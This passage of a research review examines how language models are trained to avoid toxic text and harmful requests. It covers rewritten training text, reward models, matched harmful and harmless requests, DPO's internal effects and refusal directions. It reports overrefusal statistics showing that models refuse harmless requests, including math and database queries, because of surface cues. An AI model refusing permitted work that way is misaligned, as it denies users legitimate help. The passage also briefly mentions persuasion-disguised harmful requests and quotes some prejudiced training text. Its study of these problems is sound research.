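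In GPT2-XL, rewriting from a prompt alone did little, and most of the improvement came after the researchers added the token penalties. This suggests that word choice in the training text mattered a great deal. But the penalties depend on context, so they are more flexible than a list of banned words.

Part of the fall in toxicity probability may also be an artefact of repetition. After training, the 25 continuations of each prompt repeated one another much more, and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25, so repetition can lower it without making the average continuation less toxic. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, 25 independent continuations include at least one toxic text 53% of the time. If repetition makes them equivalent to only 12 independent continuations,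 the figure is 31%. Li and colleagues' results are less open to this objection because average toxicity fell as well.

The researchers also counted toxic words, which fell from 37.9 to 22.6 per thousand tokens in the seen categories and from 27.6 to 19.2 in the unseen one. But their list of toxic words is the 50 most characteristic word stems in the original hate speech, which include "think", "good", "love", "gay", "black" and "jews" as well as obscenities and slurs. A lower count could mean that the model writes fewer slurs or that it mentions gay people, Black people or Jews less often.

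Output length changed less, with the average continuation falling from 17.9 to 16.4 tokens in the seen categories and from 18.1 to 17.1 in the unseen one. The share of empty outputs rose from 1.1% to 1.7% in both groups, so empty outputs alone do not explain the lower toxicity.

Some of the rewritten training text is still hateful. HSPD rewrote a claim that Jews are in charge as "the Jews have taken control", replacing a slur but keeping the claim. Another rewritten passage describes feeling uneasy when a Black man enters the writer's bookshop. A model trained to imitate such texts learns to express prejudice politely. After training on HSPD text, LLaMA2-7B wrote in one published continuation that it is "a common belief that there are no 'good women'".

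The evaluation is poorly suited to detecting this problem because Detoxify both selects the rewrites and scores the models trained on them. Success on an unseen category shows that the effect extends beyond slurs for the groups in the training text, but the model still may not recognise harm, since general insults and obscenities can occur in any category.

### Reward models trained with ties

In theory, adding pairs that differ only in wording, with neither text better, can keep a model from confusing harm with wording. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea for general answer quality. Its method, CROME, adds two kinds of artificial pairs to an ordinary preference data set.

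To make a causal pair, a language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites the answer to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer. These pairs train the reward model to respond to the attribute that changed.

To make a neutral pair, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to it, so they label the pair as a tie. The answers still differ in length, format and style, and training on the tie teaches the reward model to ignore those differences. The loss for a tie has the same effect as including the pair twice, once in each order. The researchers then score the artificial pairs with an ordinary reward model, trained on the original data, and keep those on which it is uncertain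 or wrong.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the starting model, CROME did so in 87.1% of the safety cases, compared with 77.5% for an ordinary reward model and 74.7% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The paper's text gives the largest safety gain over RRM as 13.18 points, but the largest in its results table is 12.44. The gain was smaller with other starting models, though at least six points in every comparison.

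Srivastava and colleagues also tested sensitivity to wording directly, using 23 kinds of change that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. CROME ranked answers more accurately than the other two methods on 21 of them. But all the reward models still depended considerably on wording. CROME's accuracy was about 20% lower than on the unchanged benchmark, and RRM's was about 22% lower.

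In a further test, Gemma wrote several answers to each prompt and the reward model selected one. Using CROME to select answers reduced harmful answers to harmful prompts and kept the refusal rate on harmless prompts about the same. Measuring both errors is a clear advantage over a toxicity score, which can't penalise needless refusals. The test comes closer than the others to separating harm from lexical cues, but it has no separate results for harmless prompts with alarming words or harmful prompts without them.

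The attributes in CROME describe the general quality of answers, and developers would need to change its neutral pairs before using them for toxicity. An accurate answer about tax law has no value when the question is about gardening, so it makes sense to label it a tie with another irrelevant answer. But an insult is toxic whatever the question, so labelling an insulting answer and a civil one as a tie would train the reward model to ignore the difference it should learn.

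Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs that would fit better, in which an answer and a paraphrase with the same content are again labelled as a tie. For toxicity, the pair could be praise of a sandwich with and without an obscenity. Adding these pairs also made reward models more robust than training on causal pairs alone, but the researchers warn that a paraphrase can change the content by accident. Someone would therefore have to check that both versions were harmless.

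## Training experiments with matched harmful and benign requests

CROME works through a reward model, but developers often teach a chatbot to refuse by fine-tuning it directly on harmful requests, with refusals as the target answers. Matched training data pair each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, which has a helpful answer as its target. For toxicity, one request might ask for a joke that mocks immigrants, and the other for an explanation of why jokes that mock immigrants offend people. The model can't use the words they share to decide which request to refuse.

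### Refusal triggers

Training only on harmful requests does not teach a model to distinguish the harmful part of a request from the rest. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?", from a user who wants actors to pose as genuine customers. The deception justifies a refusal, but the request also contains "can you help me" and mentions making a video and endorsing a product. If these elements appear in training only in requests that are refused, they predict refusal as well as the deception does. The paper calls such harmless elements refusal triggers.

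Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the same spillover in terms of gradients. Training a model to refuse request $x$ changes the probability that it refuses another request $x'$ roughly in proportion to their similarity:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

$K$ measures how similarly two requests affect the model's parameters. In the experiments, $K$ was high between toxic requests and harmless ones that only sounded toxic. It stayed high throughout fine-tuning, and refusals of both kinds of request rose together.

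To test for triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request to keep those events but remove the harm. They accepted a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a request for how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely".

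GPT-4o then reworded each counterpart at three levels of increasing distance. Level 1 uses different words but keeps every entity, event and action. Level 2 may drop one of them, and Level 3 may drop any number. At Level 3, the filing cabinet request becomes "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

The training loss combines harmful requests $x^h$, paired with refusals $y^r$, and harmless requests $x^b$, paired with helpful answers $y^a$:

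$$L = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x^h_i, y^r_i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x^b_j, y^a_j)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the model trains only on harmful requests. After this training, Llama-3-Uncensored, a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little, refused all of the harmless counterparts and 96% of the Level 3 versions, up from 4% and 2% before training. With mixed training at $\alpha = 0.2$, it refused 71% of the harmless counterparts, 71% of the Level 1 versions, 64% at Level 2 and 45% at Level 3.

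Refusals barely changed at Level 1, where only the wording differs, so the model seems to have tied refusal to the harmless content of the requests, not just to memorised phrases. The fall at Level 3 is harder to interpret, because a vaguer request also contains less that could trigger a refusal. Before Xue and colleagues trained it with a variant of the method, Llama 2 refused 22% of the counterparts but only 3% of the Level 3 versions.

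### 248 matched examples against 22,000 generic ones

If a model has learned to associate refusal with harmless content, the obvious remedy is to train it on the same content paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table shows their results for Llama-3-Uncensored after supervised training.

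| Test set | Before training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| Koala (general requests) | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless but alarming) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
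| *Harmful requests answered* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The model trained on matched examples did far better on harmless requests but was somewhat less safe. It still refused more than half of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench and OR-Bench-Hard.

Xue and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and as compliance otherwise. This method misses evasive answers to harmless requests. It also counts a harmless reply to a harmful request as a failure if the reply lacks such a phrase. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, considered keyword matching too imprecise and used a language model as the judge instead.

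The mathematics result is odd because school problems contain hardly any alarming words. Xue and colleagues point to words such as "inject" and "drop", which are dangerous in some contexts and routine in others, but that explains the result for database queries better than the one for mathematics. Another possible explanation is that Alpaca's requests also differ from the harmful ones in style, so a model could learn to answer whatever resembles Alpaca and refuse everything else. Matched benign requests would prevent this because they resemble the harmful ones in style.

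The size of the advantage also depends on the training method. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the model refused no mathematics problems with either kind of harmless data. Generic data doesn't always lead to a refusal rate as high as 99.85%. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and the model refused 41% of their OR-Bench prompts, though the comparison is loose because they used a different starting model and data mixture.

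Refusals on Koala increased when the matched examples were less close to the harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with Level 2 versions, refusals rose from 21% to 55%. With Level 3 versions, refusals reached 60%, slightly more than with Alpaca. Compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to between 3% and 4%.

Xue and colleagues claim too much when they write that their method makes models refuse harmless requests less often than before training. The refusal rate fell in only two of their 20 comparisons, which cover five test sets and four combinations of model and training method. Llama 2's refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench fell from 56% to 39%. Llama-3-Uncensored, trained by reinforcement learning, went from 5.00% to 4.44% on Koala, which looks like a difference of one request. None of the results in the table above is below its starting level.

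### The wording of the refusal

The target answers also affect which cues a model learns. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 general instructions, changing only the form of the refusals. On the harmless requests in XSTest, which contain alarming words, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% after training on both parts and 71% after training on the rationale alone. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

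In the most direct test of learning from individual words, Kim and Kim chose five alarming words and trained one model for each. All five models trained on the same harmful requests, but the stock statement appeared only in answers to the roughly 51 requests that contained the model's chosen word. The other answers gave only the rationale. Each model then received 50 harmless requests for each of the five words.

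| Word in the harmless request | Compliance, no stock statements | Compliance, statement tied to another word | Compliance, statement tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 80–86% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 80–86% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 64–70% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88–90% | 72% |

Compliance was always lowest for the word tied to the statement, which is good evidence of cue learning because nothing else about the training differed. But the effects are modest, with compliance only two to eight requests out of 50 below the lowest result for a statement tied to another word. For "money", most of the fall occurred whichever word the statement was tied to.

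A fixed opening can cause the same problem even when it isn't an apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%. A fixed opening is easy for the model to learn, and the model may be able to predict it from easily recognised words in the request alone. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%.

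These results complicate the comparison between matched and generic data, because a developer can reduce overrefusal considerably by training on explanations that name the harm, without adding any harmless counterparts.

### Boundary-aware self-distillation

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used matched requests to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. Qwen wrote its own training answers, a method called self-distillation. The researchers added an instruction to refuse to each harmful request, and a second model, WildGuard, checked that Qwen had refused. A single attempt left 19.88% of the harmful requests without an accepted refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%, which kept the difficult requests in the training data.

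Training on these refusals alone raised the refusal rate for manipulative political requests from 9% to 85%. Although all the training requests were political, the average rate of unsafe responses on three general tests of harmful requests also fell, from 26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, so the fall in unsafe responses is weak evidence that it generalised from political manipulation to harm in general.

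The researchers made each boundary pair by generating two requests about the same subject. In one pair, the harmless request is to describe the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the harmful one is to argue that the force enforced the policy maliciously. It is debatable whether a chatbot should refuse the harmful request, and López-Ávila and colleagues leave that choice to whoever deploys the model.

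The training loss rewards refusals of harmful requests and penalises departures from the original model's output probabilities on harmless ones, so that the model keeps answering those as before. Adding about 5,000 harmless requests from boundary pairs lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests in 1,539 new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. The rate for harmful requests in those pairs fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

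A second experiment added a checked version of these requests to a training mixture that already contained general harmless data. The experiment also used a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Boundary requests in training | Manipulative requests refused | Matched factual requests refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
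|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | No | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | Yes | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% |

Both models got much better at distinguishing manipulation from factual questions, but neither refused fewer XSTest prompts. If they had learned to judge the intent of requests in general, they would probably have improved on XSTest too.

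### FakeHarm and its filters

For overrefusal caused by alarming words, López-Ávila and colleagues built a separate collection, FakeHarm. It contains harmless requests only, of 18 types:

- Words and phrases: homonyms, figurative language, definitions, policy terminology, political metaphors, and harmless jargon from other cultures.
- Targets and settings: dangerous verbs with safe targets, sensitive terms in safe contexts, discrimination against things that aren't groups of people, and impossible forms of discrimination against real groups.
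- People and facts: historical events, public information about public entities, the private details of fictional characters, harmful themes in fiction, the public records of real people, and statistics.
- Forms of discussion: academic questions about religious doctrine, and journalistic or satirical exaggeration.

The requests' topics include shooting in competitive games, morphine in academic chemistry and liquidating assets in venture capital. The homonym type accounts for 3,302 of the 11,955 final requests, and the impossible discrimination type for only 60.

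Two filters reduced the collection from 12,175 requests to 11,955. WildGuard rejected 157 as harmful, and the researchers dropped another 63 because Qwen had not given an answer that counted as compliance. The small number of rejections suggests that the generator followed its instructions well, or that WildGuard fails to recognize the same kinds of harm as the generator. WildGuard also judged the refusals in the final tests.

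Which model wrote the answers probably mattered more than whether they were checked. Replacing another model's answers to general harmless requests with Qwen's own checked answers lowered refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, but both the model and the checking changed in these comparisons. For the boundary requests, Qwen had written the answers in both versions, and checking them brought no significant further improvement.

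Adding FakeHarm to refusal training sharply reduced refusals on XSTest, according to plots by López-Ávila and colleagues, who give no exact figures. They report the effect on unsafe responses inconsistently. The main text says that unsafe responses also fell, while a figure caption says that they rose from near zero. The caption is more plausible, because they had almost no room to fall.

XSTest is also an easy test for FakeHarm, because ten of FakeHarm's 18 types correspond to XSTest's ten types of safe prompt. Those ten supply three quarters of FakeHarm's requests. The improvement shows that a model can learn these types from new examples, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle types missing from the training data.

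### How closely other data sets match requests

Researchers have matched harmful and benign requests in several ways, and each leaves different cues for telling them apart. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) keeps the sentence structure and mostly changes the dangerous part, so a request for instructions for making a bomb becomes one for making a cake. A list of dangerous nouns could identify the harmful request in many of these pairs.

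*The Safety Operator* (2026) uses 200 synthetic pairs, each matching a direct hazardous request with a harmless one that keeps the sensitive words but has an ambiguous, educational or narrative framing. A word list would do badly at telling the two apart, but a model trained on the pairs could learn to treat stories and lessons as safe. The filing cabinet example has a similar weakness because "legally and securely" appears only in the harmless version.

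*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is stricter. Each of its 115 sets contains benign, malicious and dual-use versions of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. All versions in a set must match in underlying task, level of detail and complexity. The dataset excludes sets in which a model still misclassified the intent after revision. The sets were designed for evaluation, but the same method could produce training pairs.

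FalseReject is much larger, with about 15,000 training requests in 44 categories, but it does not pair each request with a harmful one. One language model writes harmless requests that sound dangerous, using people, objects and ideas taken from harmful ones, and another judges whether they are safe. The dataset includes only requests that at least one of several models refused. Each target answer describes both safe and unsafe interpretations of the request, responds to the safe one and warns about the other. Zhang and colleagues report that training on these answers substantially reduces overrefusal. A model could achieve some of this reduction by giving every sensitive request a cautious answer, without deciding which requests are harmful.

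Filters can also remove the most useful examples. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects harmless requests with suspicious framing, such as role play, and samples four responses to each from the model. It discards the requests that the model never answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this removed 9% of the requests, presumably the ones the model most needed to learn to answer.

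### Intent or a finer set of cues

Matching prevents a model from telling requests apart by the cues they share, but differences other than intent can remain. In both of the boundary pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues publish, the harmless request is a question beginning with "What", while the harmful one is a command beginning with "Advocate" or "Write". A model could separate these pairs by grammar. This rule might also work on the new pairs, because they came from the same generator, but it would fail on a polite question that asks for propaganda.

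Models can learn to answer or refuse based on how a request is worded. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that in safety training for models that process images and text, "what" became associated with answering, and "share" and "can" with refusing. Adding harmless commands and harmful questions to the training data would weaken this cue, much as using a mixture of edits weakens individual cues in classifier training.

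Lu and colleagues trained models to represent XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and 500 toxic ones differently before teaching the models to refuse. The prompts were not individually matched. Llama-3-8B then complied with 85% of OR-Bench prompts, compared with 59% when they only added the XSTest prompts to ordinary fine-tuning. Safety scores were 91% with both methods, but accuracy on some knowledge tests fell. The improvement carried over to prompts absent from training, which is encouraging. But OR-Bench, like XSTest, consists of harmless requests that sound toxic, so the same kind of distinction may suffice for both.

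Results from Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, show that measuring overrefusal with XSTest alone can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,000 harmful and harmless requests, paired with answers that reasoned about consequences. Many of the requests sounded either more dangerous or safer than they were. After training, compliance on XSTest rose from 66% to 71%, which would suggest less overrefusal. But on their own test, which varies the apparent danger of the background separately from the harm of the question, refusals of harmless requests rose from 26% to 53%, and compliance with harmful requests fell from 61% to 17%.

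Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did hold out harmful categories in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained a Mistral model on safety examples about either harassment or illegal acts, after removing any that also belonged to a chosen test category, such as weapons. The trained models were safer than the original even in the removed categories. However, the safety benchmark contains only harmful requests, so a model that refuses more of everything would also improve on it, as the political experiment showed.

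A stronger experiment would leave out one type of request from both the harmful and benign training examples. With FakeHarm, for example, researchers could remove all figurative language from training, then test the model on harmless metaphors about violence and on threats that use similar metaphors. If the model learned to recognize intent, it should answer the harmless requests and refuse the threats about as well as it handles familiar types. It should make many more errors on at least one of the two if it learned separate cues for each type. The test would also need to vary grammar and framing independently of harm, so that the model couldn't succeed by answering questions and refusing commands.

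## Measurements inside trained models

A model that has stopped writing toxic text may no longer represent toxicity internally, or may still represent it as before without expressing it. Its outputs can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers record the numbers the model computes while processing a text, then change some of those numbers and see how the output changes.

### Directions, neurons and interventions

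A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this list into probabilities for the next token. The first of these studies uses GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers.

Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ has a fixed value vector $v_i$ and an activation $m_i$ that depends on the text. Together, a layer's neurons add

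$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

to the residual stream. With a positive activation, a neuron makes a word more likely if the word's own vector points in a similar direction to $v_i$. Researchers can therefore describe a neuron by listing the words it promotes most.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, such as the residual stream. It assigns a weight to each activation value, and these weights define a direction. The further a text's activations lie along that direction, the higher the probe's toxicity score. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model uses that information.

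Interventions can test whether a model's internal activations affect its output. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, as the model generates text. Activation patching replaces selected activations with values from another run or another version of the model, without changing the model's weights.

### How DPO changed GPT-2

Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2 medium's last layer, using 561,808 Jigsaw comments. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They searched for neurons whose value vectors pointed in a similar direction to the probe's vector. Several of these promote obscenities, but one promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

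Subtracting the direction while GPT-2 generated text lowered the text's Perspective toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic continuations.

DPO on the 24,576 pairs lowered the score further, to 0.208, with little loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Yet the weights hardly changed, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The toxic value vectors remained, but their neurons were less active on the same prompts.

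Lee and colleagues explain this as the sum of many small changes. Each earlier layer shifts the residual stream slightly, so it activates the toxic neurons less strongly when it reaches them. They suggest that the changes stay small because DPO discourages departures from the original model. They also restored the original level of toxicity without retraining, which confirms that DPO had suppressed the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it.

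### The probe behind the pairs

The same probe had steered GPT-2 when it wrote the dispreferred continuations. The words nearest to the probe's direction are mostly obscenities, so swearing was probably the easiest way to raise the probe's toxicity rating. The preferred and dispreferred continuations may therefore have differed mainly in word choice before DPO began.

The list of nearest words doesn't show whether the direction represents obscenity or contempt in general, because comparing a direction with a vocabulary can only return words. A direction for contempt might also have obscenities nearest to it, since few other single words express contempt so clearly. Counting the dispreferred continuations that are insulting but not obscene would be more informative. Lee and colleagues released the pairs but did not report that count.

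They did publish continuations of three prompts that had all led GPT-2 to the same swear word.

| Prompt | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| "So I'm starting to think she's full of" | "s**t" | "it" |
| "You are such a piece of" | "s**t" | "work", then praise for the person's work |
| "Holy" | "s**t", then delight about a book | "cow", then praise for a book |

In the first example, the swear word is gone but the accusation remains, since "full of it" also means that someone is talking nonsense. The third example had no harm to remove. The message changed only in the second, from abuse to admiration, and avoiding one word could explain even that. A language model builds on what it has already written, so writing "work" instead of the obscenity makes a friendly continuation much more likely. A change in word choice can therefore make a model's messages less harmful even if the model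 has learned nothing about harm.

### Toxic neurons explain little of the change

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons. They used the same pairs to train GPT-2 medium and three larger models. For each model, they chose the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe, then ran the original model with those neurons' activations set to their average values after DPO. If the explanation were right, the patched model should have been almost as harmless as the trained one.

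DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210, a fall of 0.335. (These scores come from Detoxify, so they differ from the Perspective scores that Lee and colleagues reported.) Patching the 256 toxic neurons lowered the score only to 0.465, a fall of 0.080, so these neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5%.

| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO |
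|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Most of the effect came from small changes spread over very many neurons. If $w$ is the probe's direction, neuron $i$ contributes

$$m_i\, \frac{v_i \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

to toxicity as the probe measures it. Both factors can be negative. Suppose a neuron's value vector points away from toxicity, so that the second factor is −2, and its activation is −0.10. It then contributes +0.20. If DPO raises the activation to −0.05, the contribution falls to +0.10. This neuron makes the text less toxic by becoming less negative, although it was never a toxic neuron. (The figures are invented.)

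Yang and colleagues divided all the neurons whose contribution fell during DPO into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the original activation was positive or negative. In GPT-2, patching the positively activated neurons that point towards toxicity lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.407. Also patching the negatively activated neurons that point away from toxicity lowered it to 0.216, the largest drop of the four. Then adding the remaining two groups, one at a time, lowered it to 0.194 and 0.139.

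Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral. Patching can exceed DPO's effect because DPO training also moved almost half of the neurons slightly towards toxicity, and patching left those neurons out.

These results are good evidence that DPO's effect is widely distributed, but weaker evidence that the four groups are distinct mechanisms. In GPT-2 the groups include 57,501 neurons, or 58% of the total, and Yang and colleagues had selected them for moving in the right direction, so it was to be expected that patching them would reduce toxicity.

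### A direction made from ten words

Yang and colleagues also tried to imitate DPO without training. They changed the activations of a large share of neurons by 1% each, in whichever way lowered toxicity according to the probe. They then replaced the probe with a much cruder direction, the average vector of five swear words minus the average vector of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome".

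Editing 60% of the neurons using this direction produced scores close to those after DPO. GPT-2 scored 0.238, Llama 0.258, Gemma 0.216 and Mistral 0.162. Gemma and Mistral scored lower than they did after DPO. The editing also made all four models somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences.

On prompts that invite extreme toxicity, a direction based on a handful of swear words thus lowered Detoxify scores about as much as preference training did. We would therefore expect a fall of this size even if the pairs had taught the models only to swear less. The models may still have learned something else, because a swear word's vector reflects the contexts in which people use it and so may partly encode hostility, and because two interventions can lower the same score in different ways.

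A single direction may also be too simple to represent toxicity. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues found three directions related to different kinds of toxic words, and the same neuron could increase toxicity along one direction while reducing it along another.

### Choosing attention heads with paraphrase pairs

The DPO studies used pairs to change a model's weights. In *CausalDetox*, Wang and colleagues instead used pairs to find and steer the parts of a model that produce toxic text. They looked at attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Models of the size they used typically have about 1,000 heads.

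The existing method of inference-time intervention trains a probe on each attention head and steers the heads with the most accurate probes. But a head can predict toxicity without helping to produce it, for example by tracking a topic that often attracts abuse. Wang and colleagues wanted to find heads that were both necessary and sufficient for toxicity.

Let $Z$ be 1 if a head shows some feature and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be 1 if the text is toxic. The feature is necessary to the extent that texts with both the feature and toxicity would not have been toxic without the feature. It is sufficient to the extent that texts with neither would have become toxic if the feature had been present. The probability of necessity and sufficiency combines the two:

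$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y_{Z=0} = 0 \ \text{and}\ Y_{Z=1} = 1\big)$$

Here $Y_{Z=1}$ is what the label would be if the feature were switched on. If 60 of 100 texts would be toxic only with the feature, 30 would be toxic either way and 10 would never be toxic, the PNS is 0.6. A head that predicts toxicity perfectly but doesn't influence it has a PNS of 0.

Wang and colleagues estimated a lower bound on this probability from recorded activations and toxicity labels for both sides of the paraphrase pairs, without switching features on and off. The calculation includes 32 numbers that summarise what the heads have in common, such as the text's topic and style, so that merely reflecting these shared factors doesn't raise a head's estimate.

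Wang and colleagues don't claim full causal identification, mainly because their estimate is valid only if the 32 numbers in the summary capture every common cause. If the numbers miss formality, for instance, a head that tracks formality could receive a high score, because toxic and polite paraphrases also differ in formality. They describe PNS as a principled way to choose heads and support it with experiments.

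Steering the heads chosen by the new method produced less toxic text than steering those chosen by the older method, probe accuracy, in all 12 combinations of four models and three data sets. Toxicity was 1.05 to 5.34 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest difference was for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, where toxicity was 45.59 without steering, 43.45 with the older method and 38.11 with the new one.

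These scores come from Detoxify. Two of the researchers also rated outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 24.0% of the outputs as toxic without steering, 20.3% with the older method and 18.4% with the new one. The two methods differ by about one output.

Switching heads off gives more direct evidence that they matter. Switching off the 36 highest-ranked heads reduced Llama-3-8B's toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209, while switching off the 36 heads with the most accurate probes reduced it only to 0.239. The highest-ranked heads evidently contribute to toxic text, but they are not necessary for it, since most of the toxicity remained without them.

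The pairs also supply the direction for steering. For each head, Wang and colleagues subtract its output on the toxic version from its output on the polite version and average over $n$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[z(x_i^{-}) - z(x_i^{+})\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z(x_i^{-}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z(x_i^{+})$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is the toxic text, $x_i^{-}$ the polite one and $z$ the head's output. The right-hand side shows that the result doesn't depend on which polite text is paired with which toxic one. Pairs are useful here because both sets then cover the same subjects, so the subject matter largely cancels. Any other consistent difference between the sets, such as length or a courteous tone, remains in the direction.

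Wang and colleagues tested a variant that computes $v$ from the 256 examples most similar to the input. Steering with this variant lowered toxicity from 0.250 to 0.173. When they shuffled the polite texts among those examples, toxicity was 0.248, and they concluded that the alignment of the pairs is essential. But in their formula for this control, shuffling only changes the order of a sum, which leaves $v$ unchanged. Something else in the procedure must have changed, such as the weighting of the examples or the set from which the shuffled texts came.

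### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that recognising harm and refusing a request are distinct processes inside a chatbot. Earlier research had found an internal direction that controls refusal, and researchers often used it to measure harmfulness too.

One study recorded a model's internal state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At each point, it calculated the average state for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. Harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered resembled other harmful requests at the first point and other answered requests at the second. Harmless requests that it mistakenly refused resembled other harmless requests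 at the first point and other refused requests at the second.

The difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the first point gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1, so the two are almost perpendicular.

Steering a model along either direction makes it refuse harmless requests, which on its own would suggest that both control refusal. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No".

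| Request | Without steering | Steering by harmfulness | Steering towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness column is convincing, because adding a direction that merely produced words of refusal should not have changed "No" to "Certainly". The refusal column is harder to interpret. The refusal direction changed the answer about the bomb to "No", so it seems to push the model towards negative words whatever the question. The unchanged "No" about the cake therefore tells us little about the model's assessment, though Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that the assessment stayed the same too. When a reader raised a related objection, they agreed that "refusal" in this test means answering "No", and that the direction may work in a shallow way by producing refusal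 words.

The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues used the signal to build a detector. In a test on the model Qwen2, it recognised 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content.

A model may therefore represent a harm internally without avoiding it in what it writes. If training on toxic-rewritten pairs penalised only swear words, for example, a model could represent a politely worded stereotype as harmful and still write it. The gap that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama, between separating toxic statements from benign ones and avoiding toxic replies, fits this description. Better pairs for such a model would need to connect what it already represents with what it writes, rather than teach it what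 harm is.

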